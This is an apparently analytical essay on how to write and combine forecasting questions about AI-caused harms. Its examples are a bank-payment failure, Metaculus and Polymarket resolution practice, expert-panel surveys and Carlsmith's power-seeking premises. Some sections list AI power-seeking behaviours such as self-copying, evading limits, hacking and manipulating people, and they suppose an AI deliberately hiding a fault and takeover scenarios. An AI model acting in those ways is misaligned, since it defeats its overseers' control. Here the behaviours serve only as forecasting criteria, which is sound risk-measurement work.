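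The last two considerations matter because forecasters and platforms have little time. In the study's first round, superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and the human expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. Working out why a bank's AI failed could take much longer, so the writer of a trigger question should leave that work to somebody who will do it anyway, such as a regulator.

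One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of an important part of life, for example by blacklisting them, and the authorities respond badly. The team turned this into five alternative events, any one of which would count if it happened by 2030. In one of them, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a democracy's national election. For scale, the team noted that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction. Comparing a threshold with known figures like this makes it much less arbitrary.

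The finished question doesn't mention the bad response. The team's rules allowed writers to move thresholds or drop conditions if an event looked so close to certain or impossible that forecasters would learn little from the answer. That is reasonable when writing new questions, but someone checking another person's published prediction has less freedom, since dropping a condition makes the prediction easier to fulfil.

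Question writers who try to imagine false positives can still miss some. Another expert suggested a scenario in which an AI system does something deceptive after its developers release it, and an investigation finds that this wasn't a mistake. The resulting question can resolve yes if a top lab reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems was deceptive, so a research paper about a staged test might count.

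### A question about shutting down an AI

The institute's question ZA50 began as an expert's suggestion about "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system." In the full version, it resolves yes if, by 2050, AI developers attempt to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown at least one "power-seeking behavior." The developers may act by choice or because a regulator forces them. The AI system must have done one of these things "autonomously":

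- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting for it
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to spread itself or to get around attempts to limit its activities
- engaged in hacking

The study's shorter summaries put "costing >$5M" straight after the words about disabling an AI, so readers could mistake it for the cost of the shutdown. The full text makes clear that it is the cost of developing the AI. This threshold excludes hobby projects but not large commercial models. The writers cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, cost $35 million to train. They don't say whether to adjust the $5 million for inflation, although their question about engineered pathogens specifies 2023 dollars.

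ZA50 allows several false positives. The shutdown has to come after the behaviour but doesn't have to be caused by it. If an AI agent opened a crypto wallet in March and its developer replaced it with a newer model in June, a literal reader could answer yes. The word "autonomously" might exclude a wallet that a customer had asked for, but the question doesn't define the term. It also doesn't exclude experiments, so a model that hacked a practice target during a safety test might count if its developer then switched it off. An hour's pause might be enough, since the question sets no minimum length for the shutdown.

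The false negatives are more serious. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto outside computers, and its developer either never notices or knowingly leaves it running because customers are paying for it. ZA50 would resolve no, because it combines what the AI did with how its developer responded. Yet anyone who fears power-seeking AI should find this case more alarming than one where the developer promptly shuts the system down.

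ZA50 also gives no source. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, described in its introduction as only slightly edited, adds that credible sources must report the attempt. This makes the question easier to settle but limits it to attempts that become public. Manifold's traders have put the chance at 66%, while the study's superforecasters gave the original 38% on average and its AI experts 54%. Some of that difference may come from how people read "autonomously" rather than from what they think about AI.

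A staged forecast would do better with two questions. The first could be whether an AI system, outside a test, took one of the listed actions without permission from anyone entitled to give it, and thereby caused harm or broke the law. The second could be whether the developer then withdrew the system for at least 30 days, citing that behaviour as a reason.

### Measuring spread

A writer can measure propagation by counting how many more organisations or countries are affected, by timing how long containment takes, or by naming a response and asking whether it failed. Two computer disasters that did not involve AI show what numbers are realistic.

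On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and CrowdStrike didn't report 97% of its Windows sensors back online until 25 July. A question about time to containment therefore has to define containment, which took 78 minutes if it means stopping the faulty update and about six days if it means getting nearly all the affected machines working again.

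NotPetya was malicious software that spread by itself from machine to machine. On 27 June 2017 it entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, and Microsoft soon found it in 64 other countries. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for the main security flaw in March, but NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it infect computers that had the fix. A forecaster could have written a question about this specific response: "Will the program infect any computer that already has the March update?"

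Both disasters would easily pass a threshold of ten organisations in three countries. A threshold of 10,000 organisations would be a poor choice even if both passed it, because it would miss a failure that stopped five of the world's largest banks. It is usually better to require a small number of victims, each badly affected.

CrowdStrike's update counts as propagation because one mistake harmed all the victims, even though it didn't travel from one to the next as NotPetya did. An independent incident, such as another gang attacking another bank with a different AI agent, is a new trigger. It is evidence that such attacks are common, but weak evidence about whether anyone can contain them. Suppose independent attacks happen once a month on average and every victim contains the damage perfectly. There would still be about a 63% chance of another attack within 30 days of any given one, so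 a forecaster who counted new attacks as spread would often report spread where there was none.

Some of the institute's questions are about repeated incidents. One requires an AI-caused event that kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion of damage, followed by another at least two years later. This is a sensible test of whether society has learned from the first disaster, but it doesn't measure propagation.

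### Two questions about bank payments

The following example is about an AI system that disrupts payments at one bank, and about whether the disruption spreads. A third question, about the harm to society, comes in the next section. Here is the trigger question in full:

> **Will an AI system halt or misdirect payments at a bank for at least 24 hours by the end of 2028?** This question resolves yes if an AI system causes a payment failure at a licensed bank that starts between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 (UTC) and lasts at least 24 hours without a break. A payment failure means that most customers who try to make transfers or card payments cannot, or that the bank keeps sending customers' money to the wrong accounts, to a total of at least $10 million. An AI system is software that uses a machine-learning model to choose its actions, whether it belongs to the bank, a supplier, a criminal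 or anyone else. It causes the failure if it takes the action that starts the failure and nobody with authority over the bank's systems has approved that particular action. A financial regulator or central bank must confirm the failure, its length and the AI system's role in a public document by 31 December 2029, or the question resolves no. If official documents conflict, the latest one published by that date counts.

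Suppose a bank engineer asks an AI coding assistant for a software update and installs it after a quick look, and the update stops the bank from making payments for 30 hours. Under the question's attribution clause, the answer is no, because the engineer approved the action that started the failure. Without this clause, the question would soon cover a large share of ordinary software faults. But the answer would still be no if the assistant had deliberately hidden the fault, so a forecaster who mainly fears deceptive AI should write a different clause.

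Or suppose a regulator blames a two-day halt on "a failure in automated payment screening," and newspapers quote employees who say the screening software was an AI model that had started blocking everything. The answer is again no, because the regulator hasn't confirmed the AI system's role. A companion question about whether the event *occurred* could keep the same event and attribution clause but let a panel weigh all the public evidence, including the newspaper reports, so it might resolve yes.

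The extra year for confirmation is a compromise, because some investigations take longer. British regulators fined the bank TSB in December 2022 for a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts in April 2018. A later cut-off would catch more slow investigations, but forecasters would have to wait until the 2030s for their scores.

The propagation question is conditional on the trigger:

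> **If the trigger question resolves yes, will at least three more institutions in at least two countries suspend payments from the same cause within 30 days?** This question resolves yes if at least three other banks or payment companies each stop making customers' transfers or card payments for at least four hours in a row, starting no more than 30 days after the failure at the first bank began. None of the three may share an owner with the first bank or with each other. Their head offices must be in at least two countries, one of which may be the first bank's. If several banks fail at the same moment, one of them counts as the first bank. The cause is the same if the suspension results from the same AI system, the same software flaw, the same attackers or the first bank's failure to pay. Precautionary suspensions count. For each suspension, the institution, a regulator or a central bank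 must state this cause in a public document by 31 December 2029. Otherwise the question resolves no. If the trigger question resolves no, this question is void.

Three institutions is a low number beside NotPetya, but the two-country rule means that a fault confined to one country's banks isn't enough.

Now suppose three banks in Germany and France use the same supplier's AI system as the first bank. They hear about the failure and switch the system off, and their customers can't make payments for six hours while staff bring back older software. The answer to the question about spread is yes, because the customers are cut off whatever the reason. Some forecasters will dislike this, because the banks acted prudently and may have prevented something worse. Those forecasters could add a question that excludes precautionary suspensions.

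A copycat attack is harder to classify. Two weeks after the first failure, a different gang uses its own AI agent to stop payments at three foreign banks. If the agent exploits the same software flaw, the answer is yes, because the banks had not fixed the flaw after the first attack revealed it. If the agent gets in with passwords that the gang bought elsewhere, the attack is a new trigger and the answer is no.

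A site that hosts such questions also has to consider the incentives they create. Metaculus normally refuses questions that could reward somebody for a harmful act, except on matters of clear public interest. Markets can influence the events they predict. *Mantic Monday* reports that Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would say. Armstrong was joking, and the market was worth about $50,000, but a market worth millions on whether a bank will fail could give someone a reason to attack the bank.

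### Settling disputes

Even carefully written questions leave some cases in doubt, and platforms settle these in different ways. According to *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member decides. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Voters therefore try to guess how the others will vote, and the obvious guess is usually that they will vote for the true answer.

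This system failed in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Traders who stood to gain from a "yes" pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. With two minutes left, an employee recommended "no", but the voters didn't have time to switch. Polymarket then changed its own recommendation to "yes", apparently to avoid being on the losing side. A similarly quick vote after an AI incident could easily reward whichever explanation was most popular that week.

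On Metaculus, only staff can resolve public questions, and they treat the criteria like a legal contract, following the text wherever they can. Literal resolution protects forecasters who read the text carefully, but the results can look odd. Polymarket, for example, had defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over some of its territory. When American forces bombed the country and captured its president in January 2026, the market still resolved no.

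Metaculus can close a question without an answer, in which case it doesn't score the forecasts. It resolves a question as *ambiguous* if the facts remain too uncertain, for example if investigators can't tell whether an AI system or its operator stopped the payments. It *annuls* a question if one of the question's assumptions turns out to be false, or if the question is conditional and the condition never occurs. It would therefore annul the propagation question if no AI system halted a bank's payments.

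*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to judge questions that no other source can resolve. Many of the institute's questions also rely on expert panels, and one relies on a single person, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It resolves yes if he is at least 90% confident that AI of the kind he has warned about exists. If he isn't available, a panel nominated by people who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2022 decides. Carlsmith knows best what he meant, but a sceptic might not want him to judge whether his own warning came true. For the companion question about bank payments, the alarmed forecaster and the sceptic could each choose one panel member, and those two could choose a third.

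Forecasters should agree on what a question's terms mean before making their forecasts. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle it. By that stage in a bet, each side can see which definition would win it the money.

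## Writing questions for the societal outcome

Payments can stop at one bank, and then at three more, without doing a country much harm, so the question about the outcome needs its own threshold. Question writers have set thresholds for AI disasters anywhere from fifty deaths to the near-extinction of humanity, and the answers depend heavily on which they choose. In a 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, but only a 5% chance that it would cause a global catastrophe, even if AI progressed rapidly.

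### Four thresholds

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the survey, which was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The survey asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and about a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity. McCaslin and colleagues asked about the human population falling below 5,000 and, in their question CX30, about harms that need not kill anyone.

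| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Serious accidents and attacks, some of them likely within a few years | Loss of rights or self-government, and the difference between a local accident and a national disaster |
| Within five years, over 10% of those alive at the outset die | Disasters deadlier than either world war | A war as deadly as the Second World War, a dictatorship, or an economic collapse with few deaths |
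| The population falls below 5,000 before 2100 | Extinction, or something very close to it | A disaster that leaves 800,000 people alive |
| AI systems freeze assets, block voting or restrict movement on a national scale (CX30) | People losing control of their lives without anybody dying | Deaths, and severe lockouts that end within weeks |

The panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is probably easier to reach through deaths. One airliner crash could kill 50 people, whereas it would take ten attacks as costly as NotPetya to do $100 billion of damage. A "yes" could therefore mean one bad accident rather than harm to a whole society. Question writers can see which half of a threshold will be easier to reach by dividing the dollars by the deaths. The panel's threshold works out at $2 billion per death. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of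 272 experts, pairs the same $100 billion with more than a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 each. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million.

Ten per cent of humanity is about 830 million people. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, so an AI-driven war that killed the same share would not reach the 10% threshold. Question writers also have to say whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10%, because about 300 million people, nearly 4% of humanity, die in any five-year period.

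McCaslin and colleagues used a population below 5,000 as a measurable stand-in for extinction. If a pandemic killed 99.99% of humanity, around 830,000 people would survive and the question would resolve "no".

CX30 is the "warning shot" question that resolves yes if AI keeps at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a democracy's national election. It also resolves yes if AI systems do any one of these things by 2030:

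- stop at least 1% of a country's people from reaching all or a substantial part of their money for a year, or lock domestic owners out of assets worth 0.5% of GDP for a year
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's people for three months
- legally restrict where more than 5% of citizens can live or work, or what work they can do, for a year

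McCaslin and colleagues' comparisons suggest that some of these thresholds are much closer to ordinary life than others. The American No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016, about 0.025% of the US population, and the threshold for movement is more than a hundred times higher. But British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, which was about 1.2% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. Many of those freezes probably ended within a year, but if banks let AI make such decisions, routine fraud policing could come close to meeting the criterion.

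The clause on frozen money would also exclude some disasters. If an AI system cut a whole country off from its money for six months, the freeze would be too short to count. An attack by a foreign gang wouldn't count either, because the AI must belong to or work for somebody in the same country.

### What the panel expected

The panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters have usually worried less than experts about AI catastrophe, so their higher figure here hints that the threshold is low.

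Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. For the median expert, this implies roughly a 16% chance of an event by 2031. The panel thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

The forecasts for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity are far lower. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause one:

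| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. The risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. By 2050 and 2100 it is roughly five times as high, which is the figure the Forecasting Research Institute uses to describe the difference. Panelists who expected faster progress to raise the risk argued that society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed 10% of humanity.

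Someone will have to decide whether progress was slow or rapid before these forecasts can be scored. In an earlier wave of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress, but at first reported their answers as the probabilities of each scenario. It corrected the report after a critic pointed out the difference.

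The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and asked about benefits instead of harms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Forecasting whether AI does more good than harm requires a different question from the harm question, because an AI accident that killed 50 people in 2050 would resolve the harm question yes even if AI had saved a million others.

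### When AI counts as the cause

The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of the "but for" test, which also counted catastrophes that would have been extremely unlikely without AI. AI had to be substantially involved in the year before the catastrophe. This time limit stops people from tracing every disaster back to old software, but it would also exclude a catastrophe in which terrorists used AI to design a virus, stored the virus for eighteen months and then released it without further help from AI.

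The "but for" test is least helpful when a harm has several causes. For example, two nuclear powers might be close to war over a border when an AI warning system mistakes a satellite fault for a missile launch, and a president orders a strike that kills two million people. If the president would otherwise have held back, the AI's mistake passes the test, but so do the border dispute and the president's decision.

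The result differs under other attribution clauses. Manifold's question about $1 billion of losses requires the harm to be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output. A false alarm is an output, so the strike would probably count. The extinction question from McCaslin and colleagues requires AI to be "a proximate cause," a legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility. A lawyer could argue that the AI was not a proximate cause because the president ordered the strike.

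When a harm has several causes, it is also easy to count the same deaths twice. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the risks from war, AI, biology and other sources, but according to one comment, it was unclear whether wars caused by AI belonged under AI. Either heading would work, but readers need to know that the estimates don't overlap before adding them up.

The panel's answers show that the choice of test for whether AI caused a catastrophe may matter a lot. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributes about two thirds of catastrophic risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% if progress is slow. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If they are right,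 nearly every catastrophe will eventually count as AI-caused under a "but for" test.

A question about AI's harm to society can mislead if it leaves out the cause. One question by McCaslin and colleagues is meant to show whether powerful AI is damaging social institutions. It resolves yes if an AI system passes certain tests by 2030 and society shows at least one sign of decline, such as a net two million people moving from democratic to autocratic rule. A coup in a democracy the size of Slovenia could meet the second condition, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

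The panel avoided having to decide whether AI caused any particular fraud by asking experts to forecast cybercrime losses under both slow and rapid AI progress. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of what faster progress would add. The panel treated democracy similarly, by asking how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would class as authoritarian in 2040. Two were authoritarian at the time of the survey, and the median expert gave about a 25% chance of at least four if AI progress is rapid. However, only one pace of progress will happen, so forecasters can't check the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts, only the forecast for the pace that occurs.

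### What counts as damage

In January 2025, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable AI model. If that loss counts as damage, AI has already caused ten times the panel's $100 billion threshold.

The fall in share prices shouldn't count as a loss. Investors had decided that companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia would earn less than they had hoped, partly because the companies' customers might now get AI more cheaply. The fall destroyed no property, and some of the shareholders' losses were other people's gains. Manifold's question about $1 billion of losses counts only direct damage and excludes a fall in a company's share price caused by harm to its reputation.

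Share prices can also fall because of real destruction. If an AI system erased a bank's records, the bank might spend $5 billion on repairs and compensation, and its shares might lose $5 billion in value as a result. The damage would be $5 billion, and adding the fall in the share price would count it twice.

Lost wages raise a similar problem. PPC Land quotes an expert who called a survey question about AI damage "severely flawed" because generative AI could do over $1 million of damage just by putting 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000 a year, out of work for a year. Those designers would lose $10 million, and two million such workers would lose $100 billion. A question about a single event excludes these scattered losses, but one about total damage includes them, so its writer has to specify whether to subtract other people's gains.

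### Trying to define existential catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a harder problem when it brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. It wanted them to estimate the probability of an "existential catastrophe," and hoped to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, as well as a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

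After interviewing experts, the institute could not find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia or for the loss of humanity's potential, and dropped both. It kept extinction and "unrecoverable collapse," which it defined as a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or a population below one million. Either would have to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years. The institute's more worried advisers thought this covered enough of what they feared.

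"Potential" is hard to put in a criterion because it refers to what humanity could otherwise have done, which nobody will observe. A dystopia is easier to observe, but people disagree about what makes one. If AI systems governed the world, kept everybody rich and healthy and never gave up power, some people would call it a catastrophe and others would welcome it. The institute's definition would exclude it because the economy and the population would be large.

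One suggested better question about AI takeover was whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. This comes closer to what many people fear, but it concerns an ability the systems might never use. The question also needs an exception for systems that people deliberately chose as their successors, and another condition in case those people would have regretted the choice.

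Because of the million-year requirement, nobody will ever be able to resolve the collapse part of the definition as yes. Two people can still use that part to check whether they are disagreeing about the same thing, but not to find out who was right. For that they need a nearer and less complete outcome, such as the loss of free elections in a named country.

### Government reactions

A government can ban an AI model that has hurt nobody, or do nothing after a model has hurt many people, so the panel answered a separate question about whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

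On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but it had heard of none that led to harm. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had not publicly shown any harm.

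The order still did not resolve the panel's question as "yes", because the models were already on sale and the criterion requires a government to restrict the initial release. Panelists who expected a late restriction had argued that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release. The order fitted that argument, though it came much sooner than they might have expected.

Manifold's question *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* covers both released and unreleased models, and the order would probably have counted if the question had also covered Anthropic. Manifold also quotes a report by the news site Axios that officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when this failed. The same order would probably have met the panel's criterion if officials had sent it before the launch.

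A second case that month was even less clear. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked for limits, and OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wide release, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." Yet Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that when the restrictions on that model ended on 30 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

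Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the government restricted GPT-5.6. Manifold's question requires a legal obligation, so a voluntary limit would not count. A writer who also cares about informal pressure could also ask whether a company delayed or limited a release after a public government request.

None of these questions should replace the one about harm. A government might ban a dangerous model in time to prevent a disaster. A forecaster who had treated the ban as the final stage of the catastrophe would then wrongly record that the catastrophe had happened.

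### A million deaths and a weak response

CX50, one of the most informative questions that McCaslin and colleagues tested, combines harm with the reaction to it. It resolves yes if three things happen by 2050:

- AI systems cause more than a million deaths in one incident, or in a series of related incidents within a year.
- A panel of experts decides that nobody with at least nominal control over the AI's decisions intended the deaths.
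- Within two years of both, a panel decides that the world's response has cut the probability of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

CX50 would resolve no if AI never killed anybody, but also if AI accidentally killed two million people and governments then took effective action. In the second case, forecasters would get no credit for having given the deaths a high probability and no penalty for having thought them impossible.

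The combined probability also hides what forecasters disagree about. Suppose two forecasters both see an 80% chance that the deaths would be unintended if they happened. One gives the deaths a 5% chance and a weak response a 30% chance, while the other gives the deaths 2% and a weak response 75%. Both arrive at 1.2% for CX50. But the first is more worried about AI and the second about governments, so they would want to spend money on different things.

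The condition about the response is also ambiguous. If the chance of another incident falls from 5% to 1%, it has fallen by 80% in relative terms but by only four percentage points, so the response succeeds only on the relative reading. If the chance started below 10%, no response could succeed on the percentage-point reading, because there would be fewer than ten points to remove.

The expert behind CX50 was worried about AI causing deaths and about the authorities failing to respond, so it makes sense to ask about each in a separate question. The question about the response should use something easier to observe than a change in probability, such as whether the countries involved banned the type of system responsible within two years.

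### The outcome question for bank payments

The last of the three questions about bank payments is conditional on the failure spreading:

> **If the propagation question resolves yes, will at least 10% of adults in one country lose access to their money for at least 14 days?** This question resolves yes if, in a country with at least five million adults, at least 10% of adults go 14 days in a row without being able to pay, transfer money or withdraw cash from any bank account they hold. The 14 days must start within 60 days after the failure at the first bank began. Adults who had no bank account before then do not count as cut off. The loss of access must result from payment failures with the same cause, as the propagation question defines it, or from an official decision to close banks because of those failures. The number of people cut off is taken from the latest estimate that a central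 bank, financial regulator or national statistics office publishes by 31 December 2030, using the midpoint if the estimate is a range. If there is no official estimate, a panel of three decides from the public evidence. The alarmed forecaster and the sceptic choose one member each, and those two choose the third. If the propagation question resolves no or is void, this question is void.

Two past banking crises, neither caused by AI, give a sense of scale. Cyprus closed its banks for 12 days in March 2013. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015, but people could withdraw €60 a day and pay by card within the country. Both crises were serious, but neither would meet the criterion. A forecaster who considers them societal harm could add a second question with a threshold of three days and a limit on withdrawals.

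It is much easier to find out why people couldn't use their bank accounts than why GDP fell. Statistics offices already publish GDP figures, but a recession in 2029 could have many causes, and economists might argue for years about how much of it came from the payment failures.

Bank shares could lose half their value without affecting the answer, provided customers could still access their money. If a government closed every bank for three weeks and allowed no payments or withdrawals, the answer would be yes, even if the closure had prevented a larger theft, because people would still have been without money. If parliament later banned AI from payment systems, that would be a political reaction, and forecasting it would require a separate question.

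The outcome question has a gap, because some banks are so large that a failure at one could harm a country without spreading. Russia's Sberbank has more than 100 million customers. If an AI system shut it down for a month and no other bank stopped payments, the propagation question would resolve no and the outcome question would be void, even though millions of people might have lost access to their money. To cover this case, the forecaster should also ask the outcome question on the condition that the trigger happens and the failure does not spread.

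## Combining the probabilities of the stages

A forecaster can get the probability of the whole banking disaster by estimating a probability for each of the three questions about bank payments and multiplying the estimates. This works only if the estimates for the spread and the outcome are conditional forecasts.

Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the next few years. In 800 of them an AI system halts payments at a bank. In 400 of those 800 the failure spreads, and in 200 of those 400 at least a tenth of some country's adults lose access to their money for two weeks. The disaster happens in 200 of the 1,000 versions, so its probability is 20%.

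The general rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability. The probability of spread given the trigger is P(trigger and spread) ÷ P(trigger), which here is 400 ÷ 800. Multiplying both sides by P(trigger) gives P(trigger and spread) = P(trigger) × P(spread given trigger). Repeating the step for the outcome gives what statisticians call the chain rule:

> P(all three) = P(trigger) × P(spread given trigger) × P(outcome given trigger and spread)

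Here are the numbers of three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Trigger | Spread, given the trigger | Outcome, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.8% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |

B and C have opposite reasons for their low totals, which the totals alone don't show. B expects an AI system to halt a bank's payments but trusts the other banks to contain the damage. C doubts that this will happen but thinks it would be dangerous if it did. If it happens in 2027 and nobody changes their estimates for the later stages, B's probability of disaster rises from 0.8% to 1%, while C's rises from 2.5% to 25%, the same as A's.

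It is easy to multiply the wrong probabilities. Suppose an interviewer asks A how likely it is that an AI system will halt a bank's payments and the failure will spread. A should answer 40%, which already includes the 80% chance that the system halts the payments. For the whole disaster, A should answer 20%. If the interviewer treats these answers as the separate probabilities of the second and third stages and multiplies 80% by 40% by 20%, the result is 6.4%, less than a third of the right answer, because the calculation counts the chance of the trigger three times. The same mistake turns C's 2.5% into 0.0125%, which is 200 times too low. The error is proportionally largest for people who think the trigger is unlikely.

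### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind about AI. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. He multiplied these to get a probability of about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six published numbers unchanged.

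Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, gave his own probabilities for the premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to estimate them too, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives their median answers.

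| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
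| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters resemble B. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but expected people to stop the damage. They also disagreed with him about whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, and he is surely right that a record of forecasting elections accurately is little help in answering it. Even so, their answer lowers their total probability from about 0.5% to 0.2%.

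Carlsmith thinks the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. "Strong incentives" and "much harder" would fail the clairvoyance test, since even someone who could see the future couldn't say for certain whether they applied. The $1 trillion threshold could become a resolvable question if it came with a rule for attributing the damage. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for each premise, the combined probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

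Companies now spend many billions of dollars a year trying to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, so a reader today might put the first two premises close to 100%. Multiplying Carlsmith's other four probabilities would then give about 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain, they will give a probability near 50% for every step. Six such steps give a combined probability of 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between the two, was largely a result of the number of steps.

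Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which ran from an early "free-for-all" through the first state votes to the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's argument that even if Trump got that far, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him, partly because he was unpopular with independent voters.

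Trump's winning the nomination doesn't by itself refute Silver's 2% forecast, but the forecast's stages allow a better test. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied about 75%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong."

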